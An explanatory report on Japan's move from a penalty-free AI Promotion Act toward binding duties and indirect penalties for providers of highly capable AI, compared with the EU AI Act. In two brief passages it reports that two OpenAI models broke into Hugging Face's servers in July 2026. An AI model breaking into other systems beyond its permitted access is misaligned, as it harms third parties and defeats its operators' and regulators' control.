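The biggest difference may be the EU's reach over foreign companies. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises that an American or British company using AI to assess candidates in the EU may fall directly under the rules, and the same logic would apply to a Japanese one. For general-purpose models, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they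 had experienced, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Japan's guidelines give officials no power to demand such answers.

The EU can require foreign companies to answer, but that power has not yet made it well informed. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the law through, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

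### Do the EU's delays support the Japanese case?

The European Commission mainly blames the postponement of the high-risk rules on a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the view of METI's experts, who had doubted that legislators could keep up with AI. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, but did not align the request with the final law until June 2025, two months before they were due. The bodies missed the deadline. National governments were late as well. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcement, according to Yicai, although the deadline had been August 2025.

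These are mostly signs of a timetable that was too tight. The first bans and the duties on general-purpose models, which did not depend on the missing standards, started on time. Legislators also kept the main high-risk duties and set new dates for them, which they probably would not have done if they thought binding rules were a mistake.

The delays do support a narrower version of the Japanese argument. An engineer can do little with a duty to use good-quality data until someone defines "good", and the EU is relying on voluntary standards for that, as the Conference did in 2017. Those standards have been slow to write, even with a law behind them. But the delays are not evidence that voluntary guidelines protect people better in the meantime. Until the high-risk rules begin, a rejected applicant in Europe depends mainly on older data protection and discrimination laws, much like an applicant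 in Japan.

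## Whether to legislate: from a law without penalties to a plan for them

Japanese politicians began to seriously consider binding rules for AI in early 2024, while the EU was completing its own law. In February a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published an outline of a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government would designate developers of such models, who would have to test them for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outside testers, and report regularly to the government. Industry would work out the detailed standards, and developers that broke the rules could face fines or other penalties.

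The government was more cautious. In a May 2024 paper, the Cabinet Office proposed matching the type of rule to the risk. It left open the possibility of legal duties for developers of influential, high-risk AI, and preferred existing laws and guidelines for the rest. In its interim report of 4 February 2025, an expert study group narrowed the case for hard law further, arguing that the state should regulate by law only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to deal with a problem.

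That test is sensible but hard for supporters of regulation to pass, because they have to show that voluntary efforts are failing and the companies hold most of the evidence. MIC's 2024 survey did not measure compliance.

The study group's draft drew 4,557 comments in four weeks. The study group secretariat's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) attributes 4,217 of them to 1,868 individuals and the other 340 to 38 organisations. Among the organisations, newspapers, record companies and an anime association had reason to want limits on AI trained on their work, while electronics and internet businesses had reason to fear new duties.

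### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament enacted the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. It set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, and required a national AI plan. Three provisions matter most for the argument about soft law:

- **Article 7** says that companies must cooperate with national and local AI policy. It is in effect the only one of the 28 articles that addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026).
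- **Article 16** tells the state to gather information about AI and to analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights or interests. The state then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".
- **The review clause** tells the government to examine how the law is working, in light of developments abroad and in society, and to act if necessary.

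Suppose officials hear that a chatbot has helped criminals write malware, and they ask the provider how it screens such requests. Unlike the 2017 guidelines, Article 7 legally requires the provider to cooperate. But if the provider refuses, the officials can only ask again or offer advice. Although Articles 7 and 16 are statutory, they work much like soft law for a company that does not want to answer.

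The government left out penalties partly because it thought Japan was using too little AI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) justifies the law by saying that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many people are anxious about it. The government wanted to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Officials expected criminal law and industry-specific laws to deal with much of the harm, and the new law to fill the gaps. A law without penalties also fit the interim report's test, because nobody had yet shown that companies would refuse to cooperate.

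### More guidelines, and complaints about them

On 19 December 2025, the government's AI headquarters adopted a guideline on the proper development and use of AI. Although Article 13 of the new law required the guideline, it is not binding.

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association had already objected to this approach. In *「人工知能基本計画骨子」…に対する意見* (2025), a comment on outlines of the guideline and the national plan, it called new legislation urgent. It wrote that it had repeatedly asked AI companies to get permission before using news content but had seen no improvement, while more and more readers got their answers from AI without visiting the newspapers' sites. It also complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments.

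Instead, in August 2026 the government proposed principles for generative AI companies, apparently the comply-or-explain code on intellectual property in Masayuki Watanabe's slides. An expert panel approved them on 18 August. The principles apply to both Japanese and foreign companies and are meant to make them more open, amid concern that AI training infringes copyright. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, objected in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) that the principles had neither legal force nor penalties, and called the regulation gutted.

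Both critics have an interest in the outcome, one commercial and the other political. Still, the newspapers' experience fits the main weakness of the 2017 guidelines, because a company that pays for articles has higher costs than one that takes them for free.

### What changed in 2026

Concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks, rather than copyright, moved the government towards penalties. In June 2026, only six months after adopting its first national AI plan, it published a draft revision that stressed the growing risk of such attacks. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, officials had in mind advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The cabinet approved the revised plan in July, with a promise to keep reviewing the legal framework, including the AI Promotion Act.

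On 22 October Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told the minister for AI strategy to review the law and strengthen the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government-backed body that evaluates AI safety, according to *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had presented the non-binding principles of 2016, told an international conference on 9 November that the review was under way.

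A Cabinet Office working group took on the task. Its seven members include professors, lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. The minutes of its first meeting, on 28 October, record doubts about Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports one member's view that voluntary information gathering was working in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 deals with cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, which would be a late stage to respond to an attack on a power grid.

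The most important evidence came three weeks later, in the working group's draft outline, which stated that some companies had not cooperated with the state's inquiries under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) notes that the draft does not name the companies or the inquiries. It is also unclear how many companies did not cooperate, or why. A company might have been hiding a problem, protecting trade secrets or slow to answer. The statement also comes from a government seeking more power, so it would be more convincing with details.

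Even so, it is directly relevant to the interim report's test. Some companies did not cooperate, even though they had a legal duty to do so and the government had asked them to. If officials cannot get answers, they cannot tell whether the rest of the voluntary system is working.

### Where binding duties would apply

At the working group's second meeting, on 11 November, its secretariat divided AI by capability and by risk, and suggested new binding rules for only one of the four combinations.

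| | Specified grave risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI | New binding duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The grave risks are that someone misuses AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that AI behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. The duties would fall on companies that provide AI services. The secretariat thought that criminal law, industry-specific laws and soft law could mostly suffice for people who only use AI.

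The draft outline of 18 November does not define "highly capable". The EU and California start from the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. One member of the Japanese working group objected that the computation needed to reach a given capability will fall over time, so the definition should also depend on what models can do. This seems right, since a threshold based on computation alone would gradually miss dangerous models that need less computation to train. But a company can count operations more easily than it can prove what its model is capable of, and the working group wants companies to know in advance whether the law covers them.

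Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. A Japanese company that only builds someone else's model into a product would probably have lighter duties, because the working group thinks the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. The working group may also exempt services that pose little risk because they have one narrow purpose.

### How the penalties would work

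The draft outline rules out direct penalties for what a company does, or fails to do, in developing or using AI. It proposes indirect penalties, which punish a company for refusing a government request or order. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The provider of a highly capable AI service must take measures to keep it safe.
2. If the service causes serious harm, the provider must report it. The government can also demand information.
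3. If the government finds the safety measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government can order it to act.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty. Failing to report can also lead to one.

The draft's list of provisions sets penalties for breaching orders and reporting duties, although one passage suggests that ignoring a recommendation could be punishable on its own. In Kyodo's account of the later outline, summarised in Chinese in ITHome's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), an order also comes before the penalty.

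If a provider releases a chatbot after hardly any testing and the chatbot tells users how to make a biological weapon, the provider has failed in its duty, but the law does not punish that failure. The provider can avoid a penalty by reporting any serious harm, answering the government's questions and fixing the chatbot when told to.

This approach has advantages. A company learns what the government wants before it risks a penalty. Officials also do not have to define every adequate safety measure in advance, which was the concern the Conference raised about fixed duties in 2017. Indirect penalties also fit the problem the government has documented, because they would give companies a reason to answer inquiries.

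They are less suited to preventing carelessness. A competitor that skips testing still saves money until officials notice and object. With a biological weapon, the first failure may be the disaster the law was meant to prevent. At the first meeting, members had suggested emergency orders and direct penalties as possibilities where public safety is at stake. The draft rejects direct penalties, though ordinary criminal and civil law would still apply.

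How well the plan works will therefore depend on whether officials can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The working group wants to expand AISI's role but has not yet said how far. The LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) had asked for more, urging that AISI become a body that developers worldwide commission to test frontier models before release. A strong AISI would partly make up for weak penalties, because the government could issue recommendations before an accident instead of after one.

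### What would remain voluntary

The amendment would leave most of the present system in place. The draft outline says that regulating AI development and use as such is not appropriate, and that the policy of promoting AI does not need to change. It also rejects a single law for AI risks in general. The AI Guidelines for Business would continue to cover ordinary systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps banks decide on loans. The amendment would not help rejected applicants, or newspapers whose articles AI companies had used without permission.

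This choice of priorities is defensible because the case for binding rules is strongest where one company's carelessness could harm thousands of people who never dealt with it. But voluntary rules can also fail in less dangerous uses, as the bank loan example showed.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions (SoftBank's language-model company), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office has withheld the papers of Sakana AI and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions accepted some form of reporting but differed over how much the law should require and when.

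Anthropic went furthest, calling voluntary efforts by AI developers "insufficient" and supporting clear rules and government oversight, limited to developers of the most advanced models. It said the law should require these developers to report serious incidents and publish or submit regular risk reports, suggesting one every six months. To limit duplication, it wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries, and reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the legal duty.

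Google warned against a "rigid approach" and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release. It said that if Japan required incident reports, they should fit the existing system for cyber incidents and be limited, for example, to cases that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions wanted the government to ask only for information it needs and to protect trade secrets.

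The difference over timing matters most. Under Google's proposal, the government might not hear about a model that nearly helped someone carry out an attack, although near misses are often the best warning. The draft outline takes a middle course by requiring companies to report only serious harm that has occurred, while letting the government collect information when it fears such harm. Officials could use that power only if they already knew enough to ask.

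Google and SB Intuitions agreed that the rules should apply to companies from any country. SB Intuitions argued that otherwise Japanese companies that take precautions would bear the burden while foreign competitors avoided it. Google also wanted safety standards to cover companies of every size and models that anyone can download.

Each company has commercial reasons for its position. A company that already tests its models and publishes reports loses little from a law requiring both, and may gain if its rivals have to catch up. That does not make Anthropic's argument wrong. Anthropic, which pays for precautions, is describing the same problem that weakened the 2017 guidelines.

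Including foreign companies in a law is easier than enforcing it against them. An order would put little pressure on a foreign developer that has no office in Japan and only offers a model for download, and such a developer might not count as a provider of an AI *service*. Members of the working group raised the related problem of downloadable models whose developer is unknown, and the draft outline has no clear answer.

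### The outline of 27 November

The government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November 2026. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A longer version of the report, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), confirms the duty to report serious incidents, the power to make recommendations and issue orders, and the penalties for businesses that disobey orders.

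According to ITHome's summary of the Kyodo report, the safety measures would require providers to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Providers would also have to prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers, as two OpenAI models did to Hugging Face in July. Someone still has to decide how often a model may fail before its safeguards are considered inadequate.

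The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and public naming of companies that do not comply. These details need confirmation because the Jiji and Kyodo accounts do not include them. If the figure is right, the maximum fine would be small for the companies the government has in mind. It would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of one trillion yen, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3% for general-purpose models. Prison terms and bad publicity would then probably deter companies more than the fine.

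As of 5 December 2026, the bill has not reached the Diet, Japan's parliament. The government wants to finish it early, and Faisal expects it in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. Meanwhile, ministers are trying to make AI easier to use. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government plans to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules for obstacles to AI use.
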